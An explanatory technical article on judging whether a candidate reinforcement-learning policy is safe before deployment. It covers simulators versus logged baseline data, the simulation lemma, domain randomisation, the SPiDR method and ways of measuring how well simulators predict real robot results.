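# Updating a policy safely with simulated and logged experience before deployment

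## Two imperfect kinds of evidence about an untested policy

In machine learning, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a warehouse robot, a self-driving car, or a language model that runs commands on a computer. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose each action from what it observes. Developers often replace a policy because they have fixed a fault or trained a better version. Before each replacement, someone has to judge whether the new policy, called the candidate, will do acceptably little harm in the real environment. Meanwhile, the agent keeps running the old policy, called the baseline, which its operators already accept as safe.

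The obvious way to test a candidate policy is to run it and count the accidents, but if the policy is dangerous, the test itself can cause them. Tangri and Calliess (2026) observe in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that developers often either run such trials anyway or rely on unquantified judgment.

A software update can also put the same fault into a whole fleet. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), the self-driving company Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars in June 2026 because their software could not recognize construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. Several cars in San Francisco and Phoenix had driven into closed zones, and the US road-safety regulator found the fault in every recalled vehicle. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reported another recall that November involving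 closed freeway lanes and intersections where police direct traffic. In both cases, the evidence came from public roads after the software was released.

### Policies, trajectories and costs

The usual mathematical model of an agent doing a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of the situations the agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability of starting in each situation, and the probability of each next situation given the current situation and action. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the current situation and action. Each step also has a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing.

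Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, treat a policy as a set of probabilities: $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the chance that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. One run of the agent leaves a trajectory $\tau$, the record of its situations, actions and rewards in order. The probability that a policy produces a particular sequence of situations and actions is a product:

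$$p_\pi(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $p_0$ gives the probability of the starting state. The factors $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ are the agent's action probabilities, which its developers can compute. The factors $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ describe how the world responds to each action, and nobody knows them exactly outside toy problems.

Safety needs one more number. Alongside the reward, each step carries a cost $c_t$ that measures harm, for instance 1 for a near miss and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected cost is the average total per run,

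$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big],$$

and Tangri and Calliess call a policy safe if this average does not exceed a fixed cost limit. (They also give later costs less weight, a refinement that a short task can do without.) Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, suggest what such a limit might look like for a self-driving car: fewer than 0.1 major accidents expected per 100 million miles.

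This standard is modest because a policy within the limit will still cause harm on some runs, and an average does not distinguish many scrapes from one serious crash with the same total cost. Its advantage is that whether the candidate counts as safe depends on a single number, which data can help to estimate.

### The right policy in the wrong world, and the reverse

Researchers usually call data on-policy if the policy under study produced them and off-policy if a different policy did (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, *Robust On-Policy Sampling for Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*). The same log of real trips is therefore on-policy for the baseline and off-policy for the candidate.

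In a simulator, the candidate policy itself acts, so its runs are on-policy. In the product above, every factor $\pi$ is correct, and the factors $p$ come from a model. Tangri and Calliess define their simulator as sharing the real environment's situations, actions, rewards and costs, and differing only in its dynamics and starting situations. They say developers train in simulators because an agent can make dangerous mistakes there without hurting anyone, and because simulated experience is often orders of magnitude cheaper and faster to gather than real experience. The drawback is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between what a policy does in the simulator and what it does in the real environment. Because of this gap, a policy can stay within its cost limit in simulation and exceed it on its first day in the real environment.

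Logs from the baseline have the opposite fault. They record real consequences, so the factors $p$ are those of the real world, but another policy chose the actions. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that keeps placing its usual order and sells out. The retailer learns that everything on the shelf sold, but cannot tell from the sales records whether a larger order would have sold too. A log's coverage is the extent to which it contains the situations and actions that the candidate would produce. Coverage tends to shrink as a run goes on, since one different action leads to a different situation, in which the candidate may choose differently again.

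Simulators and logs can often correct each other's errors, but both can be unreliable about the same actions. Developers typically fit a simulator to historical logs, so it tends to be least reliable about actions that the logs lack. Parikh and colleagues study what happens when the real system changes after that fitting. If the change affects only actions that the running policy never takes, refitting the simulator to fresh logs will not reveal it, however many logs there are. Someone has to try one of those actions in the real system, and if the action is bad, the trial does harm.

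Which kind of evidence is better depends on the case. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) compares the two at a major retailer that had changed its policy for ordering stock. The retailer needs to forecast how much stock will arrive at its warehouses, but a new ordering policy has no history to forecast from. Wang and colleagues trained one forecaster on simulated runs of the new policy and an identical one on real records from earlier policies, then compared both sets of forecasts with what happened after deployment.

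The forecaster trained in simulation did better at every reported horizon. In a year-long deployment covering about 20,000 products, its average error two weeks ahead was 11.7%, against 14.8% for the forecaster trained on real records. In a later three-month deployment, with a different policy and about 100,000 products, the errors were 15.3% and 27.8%. Wang and colleagues think the larger gain is consistent with a larger change of policy, which would have made the old records less relevant.

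Even with the demand that actually occurred as input, the simulator's weekly arrivals were off by 12 to 13%, and its simulated orders for individual products tracked real ones poorly.

That is encouraging for simulation, with some reservations. In the year-long deployment, the margins of error overlap. The simulator also replayed real histories of demand and prices, and had to model only the part of the system that reacts to orders. That simplification isn't available for a robot working among people. Total volume over thousands of products is also easier to predict than a rare accident, because errors on single products can cancel out.

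### "Semi-on-policy" evaluation

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named the problem of using both kinds of evidence together. One of the paper's five research problems about accidents in machine learning is safe exploration, or how an agent can try the unfamiliar actions it needs to learn from without trying a disastrous one. Under the heading "Simulated Exploration", Amodei, Olah and colleagues point out that the more an agent explores in simulation, the less chance it has to cause a catastrophe. They expect that some real exploration will always be necessary, because simulators cannot capture many complex situations perfectly. They suggest that an agent might learn about danger in simulation and then act more cautiously in the real world.

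The passage ends by suggesting that, for systems that go through a continual cycle of learning and deployment, there may be interesting research problems in how to "safely incrementally update policies" using both simulated trajectories, which represent the new policy's consequences imperfectly, and off-policy trajectories, which are reliably accurate. The paper mentions "semi-on-policy" evaluation as an example of a problem that was still open at the time, but gives no definition, algorithm or experiment for it.

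Later authors have used "semi-on-policy" for other things. *Concrete Problems* (2016) was concerned with evaluating a policy, whereas *Semi-On-Policy Training for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) is about training one. Its method reuses runs from slightly older versions of a policy, provided that the old and new versions choose actions with nearly the same probabilities. In *MInTRL* (2026), the semi-on-policy runs are texts that a language model writes while a second policy intervenes at some points, so a single trajectory mixes the choices of both. Work on the 2016 problem continues under other names. For example, *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) adds data from an imperfect simulator to real data to evaluate and improve a policy.

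From here on, semi-on-policy evaluation means judging a candidate policy from data produced partly by that policy and partly by another. Typically, the evaluator takes real situations that the agent reached under the baseline policy and looks at what the candidate would decide in them, so the decisions come from the candidate but the situations come from the baseline.

Held and colleagues, who cite the 2016 paper, made this type of calculation within a year. They trained a two-armed robot in simulation to swirl a cup without tilting it, then let the policy adapt on the real machine, with the force of its joints capped low at first so that early mistakes would do little damage. Before each change, they predicted how much more often the robot might break its safety rule under a looser cap and an updated policy. The prediction depended on which situations the robot would meet after the change,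 and they had no data on those yet. They therefore used the situations from the previous round, assumed the worst about every action that might differ, and raised the cap by at most 5% a round so that the situations would stay roughly the same.

In simulated tests, leaving out either half of the prediction led to damage above the limit. On the real robot, with almonds in the cup, the method spilled 7.8 almonds on average, against 18.2 with no cap. Borrowing from the baseline worked here because the steps were small, and it would be much harder to defend for a candidate that behaves quite differently.

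### A robot on a ten-step trip

An invented example, simple enough that the true answers are known, illustrates the two errors. A delivery robot makes a trip of ten steps, and at each step it goes either fast or slow. In reality, a fast step causes a near miss with probability 0.02, but the simulator uses a probability of only 0.005. A slow step never causes a near miss, either in reality or in the simulator. The operator allows an average of 0.05 near misses per trip.

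The baseline goes fast on 20% of steps. Candidate A is appealing because it goes fast on 50% of steps and so delivers parcels sooner. A trip under the baseline has two fast steps on average and a true expected cost of 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, which is within the limit. A trip under A has five fast steps on average and a true expected cost of 5 × 0.02 = 0.10, which is twice the limit.

| Near misses per trip (limit 0.05) | Baseline | Candidate A |
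|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Simulator | 0.01 | 0.025 |

The operator wants the top right figure but cannot measure it without deploying A. The simulated figure is 0.025, half the limit, so A would pass on that evidence alone. More simulated trips would only make that estimate more precise. But the operator can also run the baseline in the simulator, and would find a quarter as many near misses as the real logs contain (left-hand column). This is a warning that the simulator may undercount A's near misses too.

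The logs record real near misses, but on trips that A did not make. If the operator lets A choose an action in each logged situation, A's choice will match the baseline's about half the time, and for those steps the log holds a real outcome of the action A chose. The chance that all ten choices match is about one in a thousand. Methods that reweight logged outcomes by how likely the candidate was to act the same way can work around this, but they need more data.

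This example has a simpler solution, which is to count near misses per fast step in the logs, get 0.02, and multiply by five. That works because every fast step here is equally risky. In a real building, the risk depends on the corridor and on who is in it, and A may go fast in exactly the places where the baseline slowed down.

Even in the simple case, the log has to be large. A hundred baseline trips contain about 200 fast steps and, on average, four near misses. By chance, roughly 9% of such logs would contain at most one near miss. The operator would then estimate A's cost at about 0.025 or less, which is no better than the simulator's estimate.

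### The cycle of updates

Operators face this decision repeatedly, in a loop that Tangri and Calliess describe as "train, freeze, certify, promote or refuse, re-anchor, repeat." Developers train a candidate in the simulator, starting from the baseline, and then freeze it so that the policy they evaluate is the one they would release. They use real trajectories from the baseline to compute an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost, and compare that bound with the limit. If the candidate fails, the baseline stays in service and its logs remain useful for judging the next candidate. If it passes, it becomes the new baseline, produces its own logs, and serves as the starting point for the next round of training.

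Each round therefore depends on the one before. The new baseline's logs are on-policy for it and will eventually show whether deploying it was right, but only after the robot has acted. If the operator had trusted the simulator about candidate A, they would have learned of the mistake from about ten near misses per hundred trips, when the limit is five.

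## Training a policy in a simulator that is partly wrong

A simulator can give a robot weeks of practice in an hour. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained policies for up to 200 million simulated steps in under an hour on one graphics card. A real robot that acts 50 times a second would have to move continuously for about 46 days to get the same practice, and it would fall often early on. Simulated falls hurt nobody, but the policy can learn the wrong behavior if the simulator has errors.

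### How a small error per step adds up

The simulation lemma bounds the difference between a policy's simulated cost and its real cost. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) credits the lemma to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on efficient exploration. Tangri and Calliess use a version with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, in which a cost $t$ steps into a run has weight $\gamma^t$. These weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon. When $\gamma = 0.9$, this horizon is ten steps, the length of the delivery robot's trip.

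For any fixed policy $\pi$, with real expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ and simulated expected cost $\tilde J_C(\pi)$,

$$\big|J_C(\pi) - \tilde J_C(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0 + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost a single step can have. Both error terms are total variation distances, which measure the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to any one event. The term $\varepsilon_0$ is the distance between the real and simulated distributions of starting situations. The term $\varepsilon_T$ is the distance between the real and simulated distributions of next situations, averaged over the situations and actions the policy produces in the simulator.

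The proof starts from an exact equation. Let $V(s)$ be the real expected cost of running the policy from situation $s$ onwards, and let $p$ and $\tilde p$ be the real and simulated probabilities of the next situation. The simulator's error at one step, measured in future cost, is

$$\delta(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big(p(s' \mid s,a) - \tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\big)\, V(s').$$

If the starting situations agree, the gap between real and simulated cost is exactly $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ times the average of $\delta$. The lemma then uses the worst case for $V$, which can lie anywhere between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The resulting bound grows with the square of the horizon because a longer run has more steps at which the simulator can be wrong and gives each mistake more time to cause harm.

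In the delivery robot's simulator, a fast step leads to a near miss with probability 0.005 instead of the true 0.02, an error of 0.015. Slow steps have no error. Candidate A goes fast half the time, so its average error is $\varepsilon_T = 0.0075$. With $c_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and no error in the starting situations, the bound is $0.9 \times 0.0075 / 0.1^2 = 0.675$. Doubling the horizon to 20 steps raises the bound to 2.85.

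The true gap is 0.0675, a tenth of the bound. After a near miss the robot drives on as before, so each near miss adds only 1 to the cost of the run. The lemma allows for a mistake that also adds 1 at every later step, for a total of 10.

As an example of such a mistake, suppose the real robot has a 0.75% chance at each step of getting stuck in front of a fire exit, where it incurs a cost of 1 at every step from then on, and that this never happens in the simulator. The error per step is the same as before, but the gap is now about 0.63. Lobel and Parr proved the tightest bound that these assumptions allow, and for this robot it is also 0.63. A better proof from the same assumptions would therefore remove little of the tenfold looseness, but knowing how long the harm from a mistake can last does remove it.

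Changing the measure of harm can also help. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) scores each whole run between 0 and 1, and the part of its bound that comes from simulated dynamics grows only in proportion to the number of steps. If the operator measures only whether a ten-step trip contains any near miss, that part of the bound is $10 \times 0.0075 = 0.075$. For candidate A, the true probability of at least one near miss is 0.096 in reality and 0.025 in the simulator, a gap of 0.071. The drawback is that this measure counts a trip with three near misses the same as a trip with one.

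Even so, the lemma is more useful for understanding simulator error than for approving a policy. Candidate A's discounted cost in the simulator is 0.0225. The original bound guarantees that its real cost is below 0.05 only if $\varepsilon_T$ is at most about 0.0003, and the operator can't establish that from the simulator alone.

### Why optimisation makes the gap worse

The lemma covers one policy at a time, but training searches through a great many and keeps the one that scores best in the simulator. If the simulator flatters some policies and is harsh on others, the search tends to pick one that it flatters. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the effect simulation optimisation bias. For estimated rewards $\hat J$ it follows from an inequality that holds for any set of noisy scores:

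$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_\pi \hat J(\pi)\big] \;\ge\; \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\hat J(\pi)\big].$$

When a policy is chosen because it scores highest in the simulator, that score is biased upward, even if the errors in the simulator's parameters average out to zero. If the policy is chosen for low estimated harm, the estimate is biased downward and the policy looks safer than it is.

The effect can be large. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true cost of 0.10, and the simulator's estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 0.03. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest estimate will average about 0.025, compared with about 0.054 for only ten candidates. The wider search makes an unsafe policy look safe without improving it. Running the winner again in the same simulator won't reveal this, because the same faults will lower its estimated cost again.

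Koos and colleagues suspected as early as 2010 that the best solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena that the simulator models poorly, according to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021). *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes a recent example, in which a policy with direct control of a robotic fish's simulated motor learned to command a rapid oscillation that the real motor does not reproduce. The researchers had fitted their low-fidelity physics simulator to moderate swimming motions, and it left out effects such as the unsteady shedding of vortices. Nothing in training kept the policy within the range where the simulator was reliable, and outside that range it could earn reward that the real fish would not get.

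The researchers never ran this unconstrained policy on the fish, so the size of the real loss is unknown. They also say their experiments do not prove the general rule. Their solution was to restrict the policy to setting a handful of parameters of a swimming gait, so the simulated physics has to be right only for the motions those parameters can produce.

### Fitting the simulator to real data

The most direct remedy is to make the simulator less wrong. In system identification, engineers record the real robot's commands and movements, feed the same commands to the simulator, and adjust quantities such as mass, friction and motor delay until the simulated movements match the recorded ones. If the delivery robot's simulator used the near-miss rate from the baseline's logs instead of 0.005, it would show that candidate A is over the limit.

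Fitting a simulator's parameters to logged data works if the simulator has a parameter for whatever it gets wrong and the logs cover what the candidate policy would do. A fitted parameter can also compensate for an error elsewhere in the simulator, such as when a friction value makes up for a missing motor delay. The simulator may then predict the recorded motions well but new motions badly. Morgenstein and Masetty (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, warn that parameters fitted in one simulator may not carry over to another, because simulators solve the physics differently.

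Improving a simulator's predictions does not guarantee a better policy. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, studied a published neural network that predicts the next state of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh trained 18 copies of the network further on data from a separate physics model, then trained walking policies inside the copies. All 18 predicted the physics model's behavior better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead. Yet policies from 13 of them failed when Singh ran them in the physics model, whereas the original network had produced policies that walked.

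The study covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and the final test was a simulation that Singh had built. Still, it clearly shows that prediction error alone is not always enough to choose a simulator for training. Average error gives little weight to the rare moments when a leg slips, but those moments may decide whether the robot stays up.

*Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) describes a method that trains a policy in the simulator, measures how well it performs in the real world, and adjusts the simulator's parameters to improve that performance, whether or not the simulator becomes more accurate. This may produce better policies, but each adjustment needs real data on a new policy's performance, which is a problem when the new policy might be dangerous.

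### Training across many simulators

Developers use domain randomisation when they don't know the right simulator parameters. They choose a range for each uncertain quantity, draw many simulators from those ranges, and train one policy to do well on average across all of them. Tobin and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in 2017, and Peng and colleagues to the dynamics of robot control in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI used it to train a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube.

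Randomising the simulator during training can greatly improve how well a policy works outside it. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) describes an excavator policy that learned to drag obstacles out of soil in a fast simulator. The policy succeeded in more than 90% of attempts both in a second simulator with more accurate soil and on a real excavator. A version trained without the main randomisation succeeded in less than 20% of attempts in both tests.

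But succeeding at a task on average is a weaker requirement than staying within a cost limit. Suppose the delivery robot's developers don't know the probability of a near miss on a fast step, so they draw it uniformly from 0 to 0.02 for each simulator. The true probability is 0.02, at the top of their range, but the simulators with lower values bring the average down to 0.01. Candidate A takes five fast steps per trip, so it averages 0.05 near misses per trip in simulation and passes. In the real building, it causes 0.10 per trip.

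In a case constructed by As and colleagues, randomisation fails even though every simulator is close to reality. An agent chooses once between two actions, and either may lead to a situation that brings both reward and cost at every later step. Suppose, for illustration, that the bolder action leads there with probability 60% in every simulator and 70% in reality, while the cautious action does so with probability 50% in every simulator and 60% in reality. The cost limit allows a probability of at most 60%. Training picks the bolder action because it earns more and just meets the limit in every simulator, but its real cost exceeds the limit. No way of weighting the simulators helps, because they all underestimate the probability of reaching the costly situation.

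Widening the ranges may not be enough either. In a simulated race-car task, As and colleagues varied a throttle parameter between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in steps until it ran from 0.1 to 0.9. The resulting policies still broke the cost limit when tested in a more realistic simulator.

### Adding a cost where the simulators disagree

SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", keeps the randomised simulators but charges the policy for entering situations where they disagree. As and colleagues start from a relative of the simulation lemma. If $\xi$ stands for the parameters of one randomised simulator, then

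$$J_C(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\tilde J_\xi(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_W(\tilde p_\xi, p)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the average simulated cost. The second contains $D_W$, the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to shift the simulated next situations to match the real ones. $L$ bounds how sharply future cost can change between neighbouring situations. A policy is safe if the right-hand side stays within the limit, but $D_W$ depends on the real dynamics $p$, which are unknown.

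SPiDR therefore uses a substitute that needs only simulation. At each training step:

1. The policy chooses an action $a$ in situation $s$.
2. Several randomised simulators, eight or more in most uses, each predict the next situation from the same $s$ and $a$.
3. The algorithm computes the variance of those predictions for each component of the situation, such as a joint angle or a speed, and adds the variances up to get $v(s,a)$.
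4. It replaces the cost $c(s,a)$ with $c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ is a weight that the developers choose.

An ordinary algorithm for learning under a cost limit then trains the policy on the raised costs.

For the delivery robot, a near miss counts as 1 and its absence as 0. If near-miss probabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.02, the variance is about 0.01 on a fast step and zero on a slow one. With $\lambda = 1$, a fast step costs 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, which happens to be its true cost. A's cost becomes 0.10, and training can allow at most 2.5 fast steps per trip. With $\lambda = 0.5$, training would allow 3.3 fast steps, whose true cost of 0.067 is over the limit. The choice of $\lambda$ can therefore decide whether the policy stays within the limit, but we cannot tell from the simulators which value is right.

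As and colleagues used SPiDR to train policies entirely in simulation, then tested them on two real robots. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, and harder collisions counted as more serious violations. A four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow movement commands without bending any joint into the outermost quarter of its range. They ran five trials of each policy on the car and ten on the Go1, using policies from five training runs.

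On both robots, SPiDR's policies met the cost limit in simulation and in reality, while policies trained with plain randomisation met it in simulation but clearly exceeded it in reality. SPiDR's extra caution did not reduce performance much. On the Go1, SPiDR and plain randomisation lost a similar amount of reward in the move to the real robot, and on the car SPiDR did better because the other policies often overshot the goal. SPiDR also completed every Go1 trial without a fall, whereas RAMU, an earlier method for robust safe learning, followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. This comparison somewhat favours SPiDR, because RAMU ran with its default settings and without randomised simulators.

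A simpler approach is to train with a stricter cost limit and hope the margin covers the simulator's errors. As and colleagues tried this on the real car, and it reduced the cost but did not bring it within the limit. When they set the limit to zero in simulation, the training algorithm found no policy that met it. A uniform margin is also wasteful, since it makes the policy as cautious where the simulator is accurate as where it is poor.

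These results are good, but the developers chose $\lambda$ partly by testing on the real robots. As and colleagues recommend starting with a value large enough to make the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost, then running the policy on the real system and lowering $\lambda$ until the measured cost approaches the limit. On the car they tried several positive values, and the lowest, 45, met the limit and still performed well. Only the first trial tests a policy trained without real experience, and its safety depends on whether the developers' initial guess for $\lambda$ was high enough.

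### Keeping the candidate close to the baseline

Another precaution is to limit how much the policy may change. Tangri and Calliess train each candidate in simulation to maximise

$$\tilde J(\pi) - \beta\, \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

while its simulated cost stays within a limit. $\tilde J$ is the simulated reward, and $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. It is zero when they are identical and grows as the candidate favours actions that the baseline rarely takes. The coefficient $\beta$, which they set to 2 in all three of their test environments, determines how much reward the candidate must gain to justify a given change.

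The baseline in the delivery example goes fast on 20% of steps. Candidate A goes fast on 50%, which gives a divergence of 0.22 per step. A candidate at 25%, which would just meet the real cost limit, has a divergence of 0.007, about a thirtieth as large. The penalty therefore discourages large changes much more than small ones.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to keep the candidate policy close to the baseline that collected the data. In a second version of the simulation lemma, the bound includes the simulator's average error on its training data and a term that grows with the candidate's distance from the baseline. A simulator fitted to the baseline's logs is likely to be most accurate in the states the baseline visits, so a candidate that stays close to the baseline is evaluated where the simulator is more accurate.

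That reasoning fails if the simulator is poor even on the baseline's own behaviour, as the delivery robot's is. The divergence also doesn't measure harm. A candidate could match the baseline everywhere except at the top of one staircase, and the average divergence would barely increase. The penalty blocks large improvements as well as large mistakes, so reaching a much better policy may take many rounds of updates.

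### What a guarantee over assumed simulators leaves out

As and colleagues prove that any policy that solves SPiDR's penalised problem will meet the cost limit in the real environment, provided the penalty is large enough to cover the true simulator error in every situation and for every action. To show that the variance among the simulators' predictions can serve as the penalty, they assume that the real dynamics lie close to the average of the randomised simulators, and that the predictions always vary by some minimum amount. Their bound has a separate term for error common to all the simulators, which the variance does not measure.

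A penalty based on disagreement among simulators can fail when they all omit the same effect. If none of the delivery robot's simulators includes wet floors, they may all predict similar braking in the entrance hall on a rainy day. The penalty would then be small in a place where the real robot skids.

As and colleagues tested SPiDR and plain randomisation on six simulated tasks, using test environments outside the training set. For example, they changed masses or friction that had stayed fixed in training, or added tyre forces. SPiDR stayed within the limit on all six tasks, while plain randomisation exceeded it on every one. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers chose these changes, most of which were moderate and involved known quantities.

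In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), an agent explores the real environment until its cost so far, plus a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come, reaches the limit, and then switches to a conservative policy. This is provably safe with high probability if the true dynamics belong to the method's set of plausible models and the conservative policy is safe under every model in the initial set.

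Developers can enlarge the set to make this more likely, but a larger set usually makes the policy more cautious, and if the set grows large enough, there may be no policy that satisfies the limit. Enlarging the set also doesn't address harms that the cost function leaves out. If nobody has assigned a cost to blocking a wheelchair ramp, no simulator in the set will penalize the policy for blocking one.

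The theorem also assumes an exact solution to the penalised problem, whereas training a neural network finds an approximate one. Tangri and Calliess make the related objection that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and not to the particular policy an operator is about to deploy in a particular environment.

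## Measuring how well a simulator predicts real results

To check a simulator, researchers run the same policies in simulation and in the real environment and compare the scores. They can do this only with policies that are acceptable to run for real, such as earlier baselines, or on tasks where a failure, such as dropping a toy, does little harm. They hope that a simulator that was accurate for those policies will also be accurate for the next candidate.

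### Four measures of agreement

Suppose researchers test $n$ policies, and policy $i$ has a real score $R_i$ and a simulated score $S_i$, such as the share of its runs that fail. Pearson's linear correlation measures how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}$$

Here $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ are the average scores. The correlation is 1 if all the points lie on a rising line, whatever its slope. It stays the same if the simulator halves every score or adds five points to each.

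Spearman's rank correlation is the same calculation applied to each policy's place in the ranking. It ignores the size of the gaps, so swapping two neighbouring policies counts the same whether they are almost equal or far apart. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) takes the gaps into account:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big]$$

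The last factor is 1 if simulated and real results differ on which of the two policies scores higher, and 0 otherwise. For each policy, MMRV takes the worst ordering mistake that involves it, measured by the gap between the two policies' real scores. It then averages these gaps over all the policies, and zero is a perfect result.

Mean absolute error is the average of $|S_i - R_i|$. It is the only one of the four measures that shows whether the simulated scores are close to the real ones.

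Suppose an operator accepts a policy if at most 10% of its trips fail, and has tried four policies in reality and in two simulators.

| Share of trips that fail | Real | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 4% | 2% | 5% |
| Policy 2 | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| Policy 3 | 12% | 6% | 14% |
| Policy 4 | 16% | 8% | 13% |
| Linear correlation | | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Rank correlation | | 1.00 | 0.80 |
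| MMRV | | 0 | 0.02 |
| Mean absolute error | | 5 points | 1.5 points |

In simulator X, every policy fails half as often as it does in reality. The simulator scores perfectly on the first three measures, but it passes all four policies, including two whose real failure rates are over the limit. Simulator Y ranks policies 3 and 4 in the wrong order and scores worse on those three measures, but it correctly passes or fails every policy.

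A correct ranking is enough for developers choosing which of several versions to work on further, but approving a policy against a fixed limit requires the failure rate itself. If the operator knew that Simulator X always reports half the real failure rate, they could double its figures. Statistical methods such as SureSim and Sim2Val use paired runs to make such corrections. But the operator would still need a reason to think that the same factor applies to the new candidate.

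A correlation also depends on how much the chosen policies differ in true success rate. Suppose a simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and are unrelated to how good the policies are. If the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation between simulated and true rates will be about 0.98. Among successive versions of one policy, whose true rates might have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the same simulator would have a correlation of about 0.51. A developer who wants to know whether a candidate improves on the baseline is usually comparing policies that are similarly close.

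### Video models as simulators

A physics simulator for robots that handle everyday objects takes a lot of work to build, because engineers have to model every object and how it moves. Several groups now use a video world model instead, which is a neural network that takes camera images and the robot's next movements and generates the images the cameras would show afterwards. The policy responds to the generated images with its next movements, and the model and policy alternate until the run ends.

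Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, tested this approach in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They trained the company's Veo 2 video model further on robot recordings to generate matching views from four cameras. They used it to compare eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy, which controls a pair of robot arms from written instructions. The test covered five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typos or were in another language. Each simulated run lasted eight seconds, and people judged from the video whether it had succeeded.

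The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. However, the simulated rates were too low. An operator who did not correct for this would tend to reject good policies, which is a safer mistake than accepting bad ones.

The researchers also tested the simulator in conditions unlike its training data. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle to the starting picture, then built the same scenes in reality. For the policy that had done best so far, the simulator predicted that the soft toys would affect its performance least and the unfamiliar objects most, and the same was true in real trials. The correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV 0.06. With only four kinds of change, that correlation falls short of the usual standard for statistical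 significance, so the result is suggestive at best.

The videos also helped explain why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, an object from its training data.

In the safety tests, Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request. In one, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the simulated gripper touched a person's hand that was close by. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first moving scissors that would damage the screen. The researchers then set up these scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour.

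This is good evidence that the dangers were real and not glitches in the video. Simulation is most clearly useful for tests like this, which would be risky to run first with a real hand. But repeating the scenes in which the simulator predicted harm can reveal only false alarms. To find out how often the simulator misses a danger, researchers would also have to repeat a sample of the scenes it predicted would go well.

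### Two tests against a public leaderboard

RoboArena is a public leaderboard that ranks robot policies by how well they perform on real robots. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used it to check a faster video simulator. Eight publicly available policies acted in the simulator for 30 seconds at a time, starting from the opening camera images of real RoboArena runs, for a total of 4,186 simulated runs. GPT-4o, a language model that can interpret images, scored each run from 0 to 5. The policies' simulated scores had a linear correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard. The evaluation took about 100 hours of computing on a single high-end graphics processor.

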